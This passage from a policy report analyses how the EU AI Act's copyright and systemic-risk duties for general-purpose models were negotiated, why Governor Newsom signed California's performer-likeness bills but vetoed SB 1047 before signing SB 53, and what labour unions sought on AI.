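The Future of Life Institute was just as selective. Its *Protect the EU AI Act*, published the same month, argued that foundation models are products in their own right because companies charge for access to them, and that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens. The Institute objected that codes of conduct are voluntary, noting that the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving a code on disinformation. It also thought the proposed technical sheets would add little, because developers would be assessing their own work.

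The institute praised Parliament's documentation rules, which would require companies to list their data sources, but again it did not mention copyright. For support, it cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which spoke for 45,000 enterprises that feared having to make other companies' models safe. This was a shrewd choice because the three governments said they were protecting European business.

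Other groups made the safety case separately. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* linked the dispute to the British summit at Bletchley Park and to the dangers of next-generation models. Euronews (2023) reported that experts had urged the same three leaders, in an open letter of 26 November, not to let AI companies regulate themselves. Creators and safety advocates wrote to the same leaders in the same week to oppose the same paper, but their statements show no sign of coordination. In Schattschneider's terms, the three governments had drawn a line between AI companies and everyone else, which put both groups on the same side.

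### Who saved the chapter

Most accounts give the main role to Parliament. When the joint paper appeared, a Parliament official told Euractiv that it was "a declaration of war". Voss wrote that Parliament could not accept the proposal, and that even minimum standards would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information obligations. He cared about copyright as well as systemic risk, and had steered the EU's 2019 copyright directive through Parliament. A vote of 499 to 28 had also given MEPs a strong mandate to refuse.

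The Commission helped by rewriting the disputed part. According to Meyer, its compromise avoided the term "foundation models" and required companies with particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer called this "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's version, but the three governments could accept it. All sides were also under time pressure, because elections in June 2024 would bring a new Parliament and a new Commission.

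Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that negotiators were still stuck on 27 November. Ten days later they had provisional terms. According to a document seen by Reuters and cited in IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, the Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk, and all providers of general-purpose models would publish detailed summaries of their training content. By then police use of AI was the harder problem, and kept the talks going until 9 December.

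Creators have a smaller part in these accounts. Meyer reports that the creative sector opposed the industry's lobbying against the rules, largely because it wanted to know where training data came from. He does not claim that this changed any government's mind. When Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024, the creators themselves credited MEPs, and CEPIC's *EU AI ACT Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024) thanked them for their "essential role". The most likely effect of the creators' campaign was to give MEPs another reason to hold firm and to make it more awkward for Berlin to block the deal in January. The chapter would probably have survived without the creators' campaign, given the size of Parliament's majority.

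Linking copyright with AI risk also worked better in Brussels than in London because the EU's copyright clause required so little. The EU had settled in 2019 whether companies could mine protected works, a question British ministers could not resolve. Its negotiators only had to add disclosure and a duty to follow existing law, so a copyright dispute could not delay the rest of the bill. They were also amending a bill that was nearly finished.

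### The duties in the final Act

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Each provider must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from data mining
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The reference to opt-outs was a defeat for the 13 federations, which had asked lawmakers not to mention the 2019 mechanism, arguing that it had not yet been shown to be legitimate or effective.

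Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack. These duties cover a large part of the frontier-risk agenda. The Future of Life Institute had also wanted providers to need a licence or an outside auditor's approval before release, but the Act does not require either.

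The Act presumes that a model carries the systemic-risk duties if its training used a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). Chun and colleagues report that this threshold was a middle ground between 10^24 and 10^26, which opposing factions in the negotiations favoured. It is therefore as much a political compromise as an estimate of where danger begins.

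A common rule of thumb puts training operations at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. Take a model with 50 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (10^13) = 3 × 10^24

That is 30% of the threshold, so the provider normally has only the Article 53 duties. Training a model with 417 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold, so the Act presumes that its provider has both sets of duties. The provider can try to persuade the Commission that the larger model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it is capable enough.

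The Act exempts open-source models from some duties. If a developer releases a model under a free and open licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, the developer does not have to prepare documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, and the exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

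| Model | Technical documentation | Copyright policy and training summary | Article 55 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24, closed | Yes | Yes | Not normally |
| 3 × 10^24, open-source | No | Yes | Not normally |
| 5 × 10^25, closed | Yes | Yes | Presumed |
| 5 × 10^25, open-source | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | Yes | Presumed |

The copyright duties apply to more companies than the systemic-risk duties do. Chun and colleagues note that Macron lobbied openly for open-source exemptions to help developers such as Mistral, but these exemptions did not extend to copyright.

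### The code of practice separates them again

The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show they are meeting their duties. Independent experts gave the Commission the final version in July 2025. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, so the subjects that MEPs had put in one article were now in different documents.

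Companies that sign the copyright chapter promise to avoid known piracy sites, obey machine-readable opt-outs and not bypass paywalls when they collect data from the web. They also have to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and give rightsholders a contact for complaints. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Its signatories assess dangers including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept.

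Elon Musk's company xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter but not the other two, while Meta refused to sign any of the code. Most other leading American developers signed all of it. One company's choice is limited evidence, but xAI's suggests that combining copyright with frontier rules can reduce some developers' support for those rules. Because the chapters were separate, xAI could accept the safety chapter without the copyright one, though it still has to meet the Act's copyright duties in some other way.

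A broad coalition of rightsholders rejected the Commission's implementation measures. In a joint statement reproduced in *European creators reject AI Act implementation measures*, they complained that the measures "fail to address the core concerns" of their sectors, despite their detailed and good-faith engagement. The measures included an official template for the training summary. Companies use it to list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but not individual works. A novelist can therefore find out that a company scraped a particular website without learning whether it copied her book.

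Eighteen months earlier, some of the same trade bodies had urged governments to approve the Act. They were disappointed about copyright and did not turn against the safety chapter, but they now had less reason to defend the general-purpose AI rules as a whole.

EU institutions had also begun to address copyright outside the AI Act. In late 2024 the Hungarian government, then chairing the Council, asked member states about generative AI and copyright. Their answers went to the Council's Copyright Working Party, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency summary of the Member States contributions* (2024), whereas the telecommunications working party had handled the AI Act. In Parliament, Voss led a separate initiative on copyright and generative AI, and in March 2026 MEPs adopted a resolution calling for fuller disclosure of protected works and fair pay for their owners. The resolution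 is not binding, and only the Commission can propose a law based on it. If it does, copyright will have its own bill and will no longer need to be covered by a law on AI safety.

The copyright and systemic-risk duties remain linked because the Commission's AI Office supervises both. They began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining providers a year later, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office checks whether a provider has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but it does not check the data work by work, so an author with a specific complaint still has to go to court. Safety researchers depend on the office even more, because nobody has a right to sue over a test that a company failed to run.

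EU lawmakers reopened the Act in 2026, mainly to revise its older parts. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* describes a dispute over industrial AI, in which the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported lighter rules for products that other laws already cover. The resulting amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As a result, the rules on general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 proposal and nearly blocked the Act in 2023, took effect more than two years before the high-risk rules that the Commission originally proposed are due to.

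## Why did California sign the actors' bills and veto the frontier safety bill?

California's legislators addressed performers' likenesses and frontier safety in separate bills, so Governor Gavin Newsom could sign some and veto others, whereas EU governments had to accept or reject the copyright and systemic-risk duties together. On 17 September 2024, Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas, AB 2602 and AB 1836, at the Los Angeles headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which had supported both. On 29 September he vetoed SB 1047, which the union had also supported and which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models.

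The two bills faced very different opposition. By September the film studios had stopped opposing AB 2602, which resembled terms they had accepted to end the 2023 actors' strike. Most of the AI industry still wanted Newsom to veto SB 1047, as did some of his party's best-known members of Congress.

### What the actors got

AB 2602 deals with contracts in which performers sign away their likeness, sometimes without realising it. *Contracts against public policy* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a clause that let a company use someone's real or simulated voice "throughout the universe and in perpetuity".

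AB 2602 makes a clause allowing a performer's digital replica unenforceable for new performances from 2025 if the replica would do work the performer could have done in person, the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated for the performer. All three conditions must apply, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts against public policy* (2024), so a vague clause can still be enforceable if a lawyer negotiated for the performer. SAG-AFTRA describes the law as stricter, requiring both a specific description and proper representation for every contract.

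AB 1836 covers dead performers. California already let heirs control the commercial use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years, but films, television programmes and songs were exempt. The bill requires anyone who puts a replica of a dead performer in a film or recording without the heirs' consent to pay them at least $10,000. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Use of likeness* (2024) lists exceptions for news, satire and biographical works, among others.

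The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the big studios' trade body, at first opposed AB 2602 unless legislators amended it, complaining that the bill would override the studios' new agreement with the union. In response, Ash Kalra, the bill's author, replaced a requirement that contracts define "all of the proposed uses" of a replica with the agreement's own wording, a "reasonably specific description". After the state's Chamber of Commerce objected to changing the terms of old performances, he also made clear that the bill applied only to new ones.

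By July the Senate committee had received no timely opposition to the bill, and the record labels' trade body supported it. In late August an MPA representative said the association was neutral, according to OPB's *A bill to protect performers from unauthorized AI heads to California governor* (2024).

AB 2602 changed little for studios that already followed the union agreement. It mattered more to performers outside the union, who often had nobody negotiating for them, but even these performers may not gain much bargaining power. The Joint Policy Committee's *A summary of recent California legislation relating to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), written for advertisers, notes that a producer might still be able to refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica.

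AB 1836 was more contentious. In July the MPA, technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it. The MPA objected mainly that the exceptions covered a use only as far as the US Constitution protected it, so a film-maker would have to win a free-speech argument before relying on an exception. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed to remove that condition. FastDemocracy records final votes of 32–4 in the Senate and 57–8 in the Assembly.

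### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 for models that did not yet exist or had only just arrived. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was ten times the one above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

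The bill also covered any version of such a model retrained with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the minimum costs would have stayed in the law.

The developer of a covered model would have had to:

- protect it against theft and be able to shut it down completely
- write a safety plan before training, follow it, and publish a copy with sensitive details removed
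- test the model before release, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Under the frontier safety bill, a developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious enough crime. The bill would also have legally protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to check who was renting them.

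The frontier safety bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million. A court could also have awarded damages or ordered a company to stop.

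The vetoed bill covered most of the frontier-risk agenda, although it would not have required developers to get a licence. None of its duties dealt with replicas, copyright or jobs.

### Why actors backed a bill about catastrophe

SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom covered SB 1047's provisions on cyberattacks and biological weapons. The union also wrote that it knew "all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", citing fake pornography of its members and theft of their likenesses, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom*. It called the bill "a measured first step" towards protecting members and the public.

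SB 1047 would not have stopped either of the abuses the union described. The union seems to have reasoned that companies that had failed to prevent harm to performers could not be trusted to prevent larger harms. This reasoning was about distrust of AI companies and did not address biological weapons, but it led the union to support the bill without asking for a clause on replicas in return.

On 24 September, a week after Newsom signed the actors' bills, more than 125 entertainment figures published their own letter. They thanked him for the new laws and wrote that SB 1047 was different because it was "about protecting everyone". They cited a warning from current and former employees of AI companies about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. They also reminded Newsom that "we voted for you" and asked him to stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants", the Los Angeles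 Times reported.

The signatories included the union's president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator and 12 members of its national board. The director J.J. Abrams, who also signed, had donated $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign. In The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, Lovely (2024) notes that the union was following 18 other state and federal AI bills that year, mainly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside its own industry that it had supported.

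Some supporters were sceptical about the more dramatic warnings. The comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff", but thought the billionaires who run the industry were creating real risks. Others took the warnings more literally. Jason George, an actor on the union's board, compared the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Robert Oppenheimer.

In a letter hosted by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024), a group of organisations asked Newsom on 19 September to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013. AB 2013 required developers to publish a summary of their training data. Newsom signed it on 28 September and vetoed SB 1047 the next day.

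The entertainers sent their letters in September, but the Legislature had passed SB 1047 by the end of August. They were too late to change its text or win it votes and could influence only the governor, who vetoed it. Anthropic had more influence on the content because it objected earlier. Wiener made amendments in response, and the company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

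### The opposition to SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI each wrote letters opposing SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, campaigned even harder against it. Meta told legislators that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto.

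NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) made a serious argument against the bill, that it should have regulated the misuse of models instead of their development. On this view, the state should punish the person who uses a model to attack a power station, much as it punishes a burglar and leaves the maker of the crowbar alone. The comparison works less well for a biological weapon, because punishment comes after the deaths. It also fails if a model causes the harm without being asked to.

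They also predicted that companies would leave California. Two trade groups warned in a letter that uncertain liability would lead innovators to consider moving (SIIA, 2024). Wiener replied that the bill applied to any covered company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the threats to leave "just theater".

The former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the bill by opposing it. Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) described the bill's requirements as premature and a duplication of federal efforts, though Congress had passed no such requirements.

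| | AB 2602 | AB 1836 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Companies and people hiring performers | Anyone using a dead performer's replica | Developers of the largest models and operators of large computing clusters |
| Main burden | A clearer contract or proper representation | Consent from the heirs | Tests, audits, incident reports and possible lawsuits |
| Opposition | Studios became neutral after amendments | Studios and technology groups opposed the July version | Google, Meta, OpenAI, investors and nine members of Congress |
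| Final Senate vote | 37–1 | 32–4 | 30–9 |
| Newsom's decision | Signed | Signed | Vetoed |

Another decision that summer suggests that a bill's opponents mattered more than its subject. In August Newsom negotiated a deal that ended proposals to make companies such as Google and Meta pay towards local journalism. Google and the state agreed to fund journalism and an AI programme instead, and leaders of several journalists' unions called the result disastrous. SAG-AFTRA had supported one of the abandoned proposals, so members of the established coalitions could also lose in Sacramento when a bill would cost large technology companies money.

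AB 2013 is a partial counterexample, since Newsom signed it even though it put a new duty on AI developers. But publishing a summary of training data is much cheaper than annual audits and carries less legal risk.

### Newsom's reasons, and the replies

Governor Newsom's first objection in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

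Newsom had identified a real weakness in SB 1047. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but a dangerous model that cost $60 million to train would still have been exempt. Developers would probably have built more such models as training became cheaper. But this is a better argument for widening the bill than for vetoing it, because the veto left the large models without the bill's rules too.

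His second objection was that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating AI by its use makes sense for hiring software, which can discriminate only if an employer uses it. It is much less suitable for a model that can help design a pathogen, because the danger depends on what the model can do and who can get access to it. The European Commission had also started by sorting AI by use, and EU lawmakers later had to add a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

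Newsom also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped to write the bill and called the suggestion that the bill lacked evidence "patently absurd". In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that Newsom had found the bill both too weak and too strong, and said he would have welcomed the criticisms earlier, when legislators could still have amended it.

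Other supporters thought Newsom had exaggerated the burden. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that most of the bill's requirements amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was, and following it. That is a fair summary of much of the bill, but it leaves out the audits and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. He did not describe AI as mainly a problem for performers, so the message is poor evidence that the actors' campaign had led him to see it that way.

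However, in an interview at a technology conference the week he signed the actors' bills, Newsom asked which risks were "demonstrable" and which "hypothetical", and added, "I can't solve for everything". Choosing between risks this way favours performers, who can play legislators a fake recording of themselves, over people warning about harms that have not yet happened, such as a pandemic caused by an AI model.

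After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to help develop new safeguards. Fortune (2024) notes that Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with more than two-thirds of the vote, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short.

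### Did signing the actors' bills make the veto easier?

Five days before the veto, a person in touch with the entertainers told The Verge that some felt Newsom had "played them" by making a show of signing the replica bills while planning to veto the frontier safety bill, which they called the "big one". The same person said that others still had faith in him. This account comes from one anonymous source, so it is evidence of what some entertainers suspected rather than of what Newsom planned.

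The veto message gives the theory a little support. Newsom cited more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days to show that he took AI risk seriously while rejecting the most ambitious bill. But the two actors' bills were a small part of that record. He had about three dozen AI bills on his desk in mid-September, according to Fortune (2024), and could have made the same argument without either actors' bill.

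The signing ceremony also did not quiet the entertainers it might have been meant to satisfy, who published their letter supporting SB 1047 a week later. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) reported more than 180 artists among the bill's supporters by the end of the month. Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, lobbied Newsom's office for the replica bills and then signed the letter for SB 1047, where she had the same access and standing but faced very different opponents.

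Showing that the first signatures helped cause the veto would require evidence from before 29 September that Newsom or his staff connected the decisions. An email suggesting that he sign the actors' bills first to soften the reaction to a veto would be strong evidence, as would a draft showing that he had meant to sign SB 1047 until the ceremony went well. If his staff had recommended a veto in August, the ceremony could at most have affected how he presented the veto. Nobody has published such records.

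Signing the actors' bills plausibly made the veto of SB 1047 slightly easier politically, but it probably wasn't decisive. The companies, investors and members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 would have opposed it just as strongly if the actors had asked for nothing.

### What survived in SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In June that year, Newsom's expert group had recommended more openness from developers, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built the bill around those ideas. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, while some federal politicians were trying to stop states from regulating AI.

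| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who had the fullest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No equivalent ban |
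| Full shutdown | Developers had to be able to do it | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and lets the state penalize them for not following those plans. SB 1047 would also have let the state challenge precautions it considered inadequate. A company that publishes and follows an inadequate plan therefore faces much less legal risk under SB 53.

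One reason Newsom gave for the veto was that the bill selected models by size, but he later signed SB 53, which used the same computing threshold. Wiener had removed the requirements that worried companies most, especially the audits and the broad liability, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes. The burden on developers had therefore probably mattered more to Newsom than how the vetoed bill selected them.

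Creative groups had a smaller part in the success of SB 53. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, none of which represents performers or rightsholders. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Actors do not seem to have campaigned for SB 53 nearly as much as they campaigned in 2024, though a union can join a committee's list of supporters with little publicity. A weaker bill with fewer famous supporters became law, which suggests that the industry's reaction mattered more than endorsements.

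In 2025 SAG-AFTRA backed AB 412, a bill to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they had trained on, according to KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento*. The bill did not pass that year, but in October Newsom signed SB 683, another law on performers' likenesses, which the union praised in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*. He had signed SB 53, the frontier safety bill, less than two weeks earlier, so he was evidently willing to act on both subjects once he found the frontier bill acceptable.

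## What did labour unions campaign for, and did they take up catastrophic risk?

Like publishers and safety researchers, unions could ask lawmakers for rules on AI, but they could also strike until employers accepted such rules. Hollywood's writers and actors did this in 2023. Wording from a union contract also helped end the studios' opposition to AB 2602, California's law on performers' digital replicas. Unions in other industries relied more on lobbying and gained much less. Few of them mentioned catastrophic risk in 2023 or 2024, but by 2026 some union leaders were attacking the race to build more powerful AI in terms a safety researcher might have used.

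### What the strikes won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) began its strike on 2 May 2023. It had proposed that studios not use AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to Vice. According to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, the two sides reached a tentative deal on 24 September. The strike ended three days later.

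The writers got a rule that AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material". This affects pay, because a rewrite usually earns less than a first draft. Without the rule, a studio could generate a poor screenplay in minutes and hire someone to fix it at the lower rate. The writers did not get a ban, so a studio can still generate the screenplay, but WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the studio must treat the person it hires as the first writer. This removes much of the studio's reason to generate one.

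Three other clauses deal with how writers and studios use AI:

- A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- The guild keeps the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts breaks the contract or the law.

The clause on training postponed that dispute. The guild's 2026 contract goes only slightly further. It requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and to report any payment to writers.

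The actors' agreement took effect on 9 November 2023, the day their strike ended. Studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the replicas for any purpose, according to the Authors Guild. Under the agreement, studios need an actor's informed consent. If they use a replica in place of the actor, they must also pay for the days the actor would have worked in person, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections* reports.

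Requiring actors' consent to replicas gave them limited protection, because producers controlled hiring. SAG-AFTRA told members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not agree to a replica. Producers had already been making scans a condition of employment, so the main gain was that actors would know in advance. According to SAG-AFTRA, members approved the agreement by 78% to 22% on a turnout of 38%, which means about 30% of eligible members voted for it.

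The union's 2026 contract, which over 91% of voters approved, also covers synthetic performers, AI-generated actors that don't copy a real person. Before using one, a producer must show that it would bring "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a replica of one. The contract doesn't define the phrase. If the union and the producer can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

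### From contract to law

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the actors' union also wanted a law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described AB 2602 as "building off the negotiated settlement of the strikes". New York passed a similar law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explain that New York's law covers only contracts made or changed from 2025 onwards, while California's can also apply to older ones, such as a 2023 contract under which a studio uses an actor's replica for a new performance in 2026.

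The Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers, notes that the union's contracts make exceptions for established animation and computer-graphics techniques, while California's laws don't. A producer who never dealt with the union may therefore face tighter limits than one who did.

The studios' agreement gave the actors an advantage in Sacramento, and frontier-risk groups had a weaker version of it. Several AI companies were publishing safety plans before SB 53 required them to, but nobody could call a strike if a company broke its promises.

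### Unions that had to lobby

Outside entertainment, unions were mostly worried about algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and judge people's work. The hospitality union UNITE HERE (2023) told the US Senate about a hotel program that assigned one housekeeper 11 rooms on two floors and sent her back and forth between the floors four times with a heavy cart. Housekeepers who choose their own order can avoid this, and can alternate hard rooms with easier ones to reduce injuries.

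UNITE HERE had already won contract language that requires employers to negotiate over new technology and covers over half its members. It wanted Congress to make it easier to form unions, so that more workers could win similar terms. It also wanted a government agency to certify software that employers use when hiring, evaluating and dismissing workers.

Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions, published its own draft bill in April 2024. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, written by the barristers Allen and Masters, applied most of its duties to any decision, made or supported by AI, that could significantly affect a worker or jobseeker. An employer would have to consult unions at least a month before using AI for such decisions, and assess the risks both beforehand and at least every 12 months. A worker could demand a personal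 explanation of a harmful decision and have a human reconsider it.

The bill would also make employers prove that their systems did not discriminate. An employer would have a defence if it had neither built nor modified the system and had audited it thoroughly before use. Workers could enforce their rights in an employment tribunal, where each side normally pays its own costs.

The TUC bill and SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier safety bill, both included risk assessments and audits, but the TUC bill made employers responsible for them, while SB 1047 made developers responsible. A warehouse company can check whether its scheduling software overworks people, but it is unlikely to discover that the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. The TUC bill would have done little for the frontier-risk agenda if passed, and it would have needed its own place in the government's programme.

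The TUC bill had no government backing in May 2024, according to Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?*. In June 2026 the MP John McDonnell told a meeting of freelance journalists that "we're not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments", according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026). The government did consult on workplace monitoring that year, which the law firm Littler calls the government's first significant step towards keeping its promises on AI at work. The consultation closed on 30 September, and the eventual rules may include a duty to consult workers' representatives, according to Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies*.

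In 2022, before the AI Act was finished, the European Trade Union Confederation asked for a separate EU directive on algorithmic management. The AI Act treats software for hiring and monitoring workers as high-risk and bans most emotion recognition at work, but it gives unions no right to bargain over these systems. A 2024 directive limits automated management for people who work through platforms such as Uber. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules for workers generally.

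In California, the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed a bill to require a trained human in heavy driverless trucks. Legislators passed it by large majorities in 2023, but Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought state regulators already had enough power. He vetoed a similar bill in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

In 2025 California's unions backed a broader bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, two weeks after signing SB 53. The two decisions are hard to explain as a simple preference for addressing present harms over distant ones. The vetoed bill would have applied to employers across the state, whereas SB 53 put its main duties on a few very large AI developers.

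| Unions | Main demand | Where they pursued it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and actors | Limits on AI scripts and digital replicas | Bargaining with studios | Contracts in 2023 and 2026 |
| Actors | The same protection outside union contracts | California and New York legislatures | New laws on replica contracts |
| TUC | Risk assessments and consultation | British government and Parliament | No law, but a consultation in 2026 |
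| European unions | A directive on algorithmic management | EU institutions | Rules for platform workers |
| Teamsters | A human in heavy driverless trucks | California Legislature | Vetoes in 2023 and 2024 |
| Californian unions | Limits on automated discipline and dismissal | California Legislature | Veto in 2025 |

### Silence, criticism and some support

American unions had good access to the Senate. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) counted 13 union representatives among the 127 guests at the first seven of Chuck Schumer's forums on AI. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum were from unions.

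The most common union response to catastrophic risk was not to mention it. UNITE HERE's statement to the workforce forum does not mention it. *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum* (Keyser, 2023), written for the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, covers cybersecurity but does not mention catastrophic risk either. These omissions are weak evidence of indifference, because the senators had asked about jobs and UNITE HERE, which represents hotel workers, had little reason to use its time on risks such as engineered viruses.

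As a federation of unions, the AFL-CIO had better opportunities to raise catastrophic risk. In July 2023, when AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, the AFL-CIO responded by warning about workers' rights and access to good jobs. In December its president, Liz Shuler, said that labour's mission on AI was "a lot bigger than the workplace". But her examples were relationships, civil rights and people's ability to finance a home (Shuler, 2023, *AFL-CIO President Shuler's Remarks Drafted for Delivery*).

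Five days later, Schumer held his forum on doomsday scenarios. He began by giving each guest up to thirty seconds to state the probability of AI ending in catastrophe. The 17 guests included Amanda Ballantyne, who directed the AFL-CIO's technology institute. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists statements from 15 of them but not from her, though she had supplied one for the October forum on innovation. She may have spoken at length in December, but the AFL-CIO left no public position on catastrophic risk at that forum.

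The clearest criticism came from Britain, where the TUC helped to coordinate an open letter sent to Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, including the AFL-CIO and the European and international union confederations. The signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, and complained that the companies building those systems were shaping the rules. They wanted attention for people fired by algorithm and artists squeezed out by large companies.

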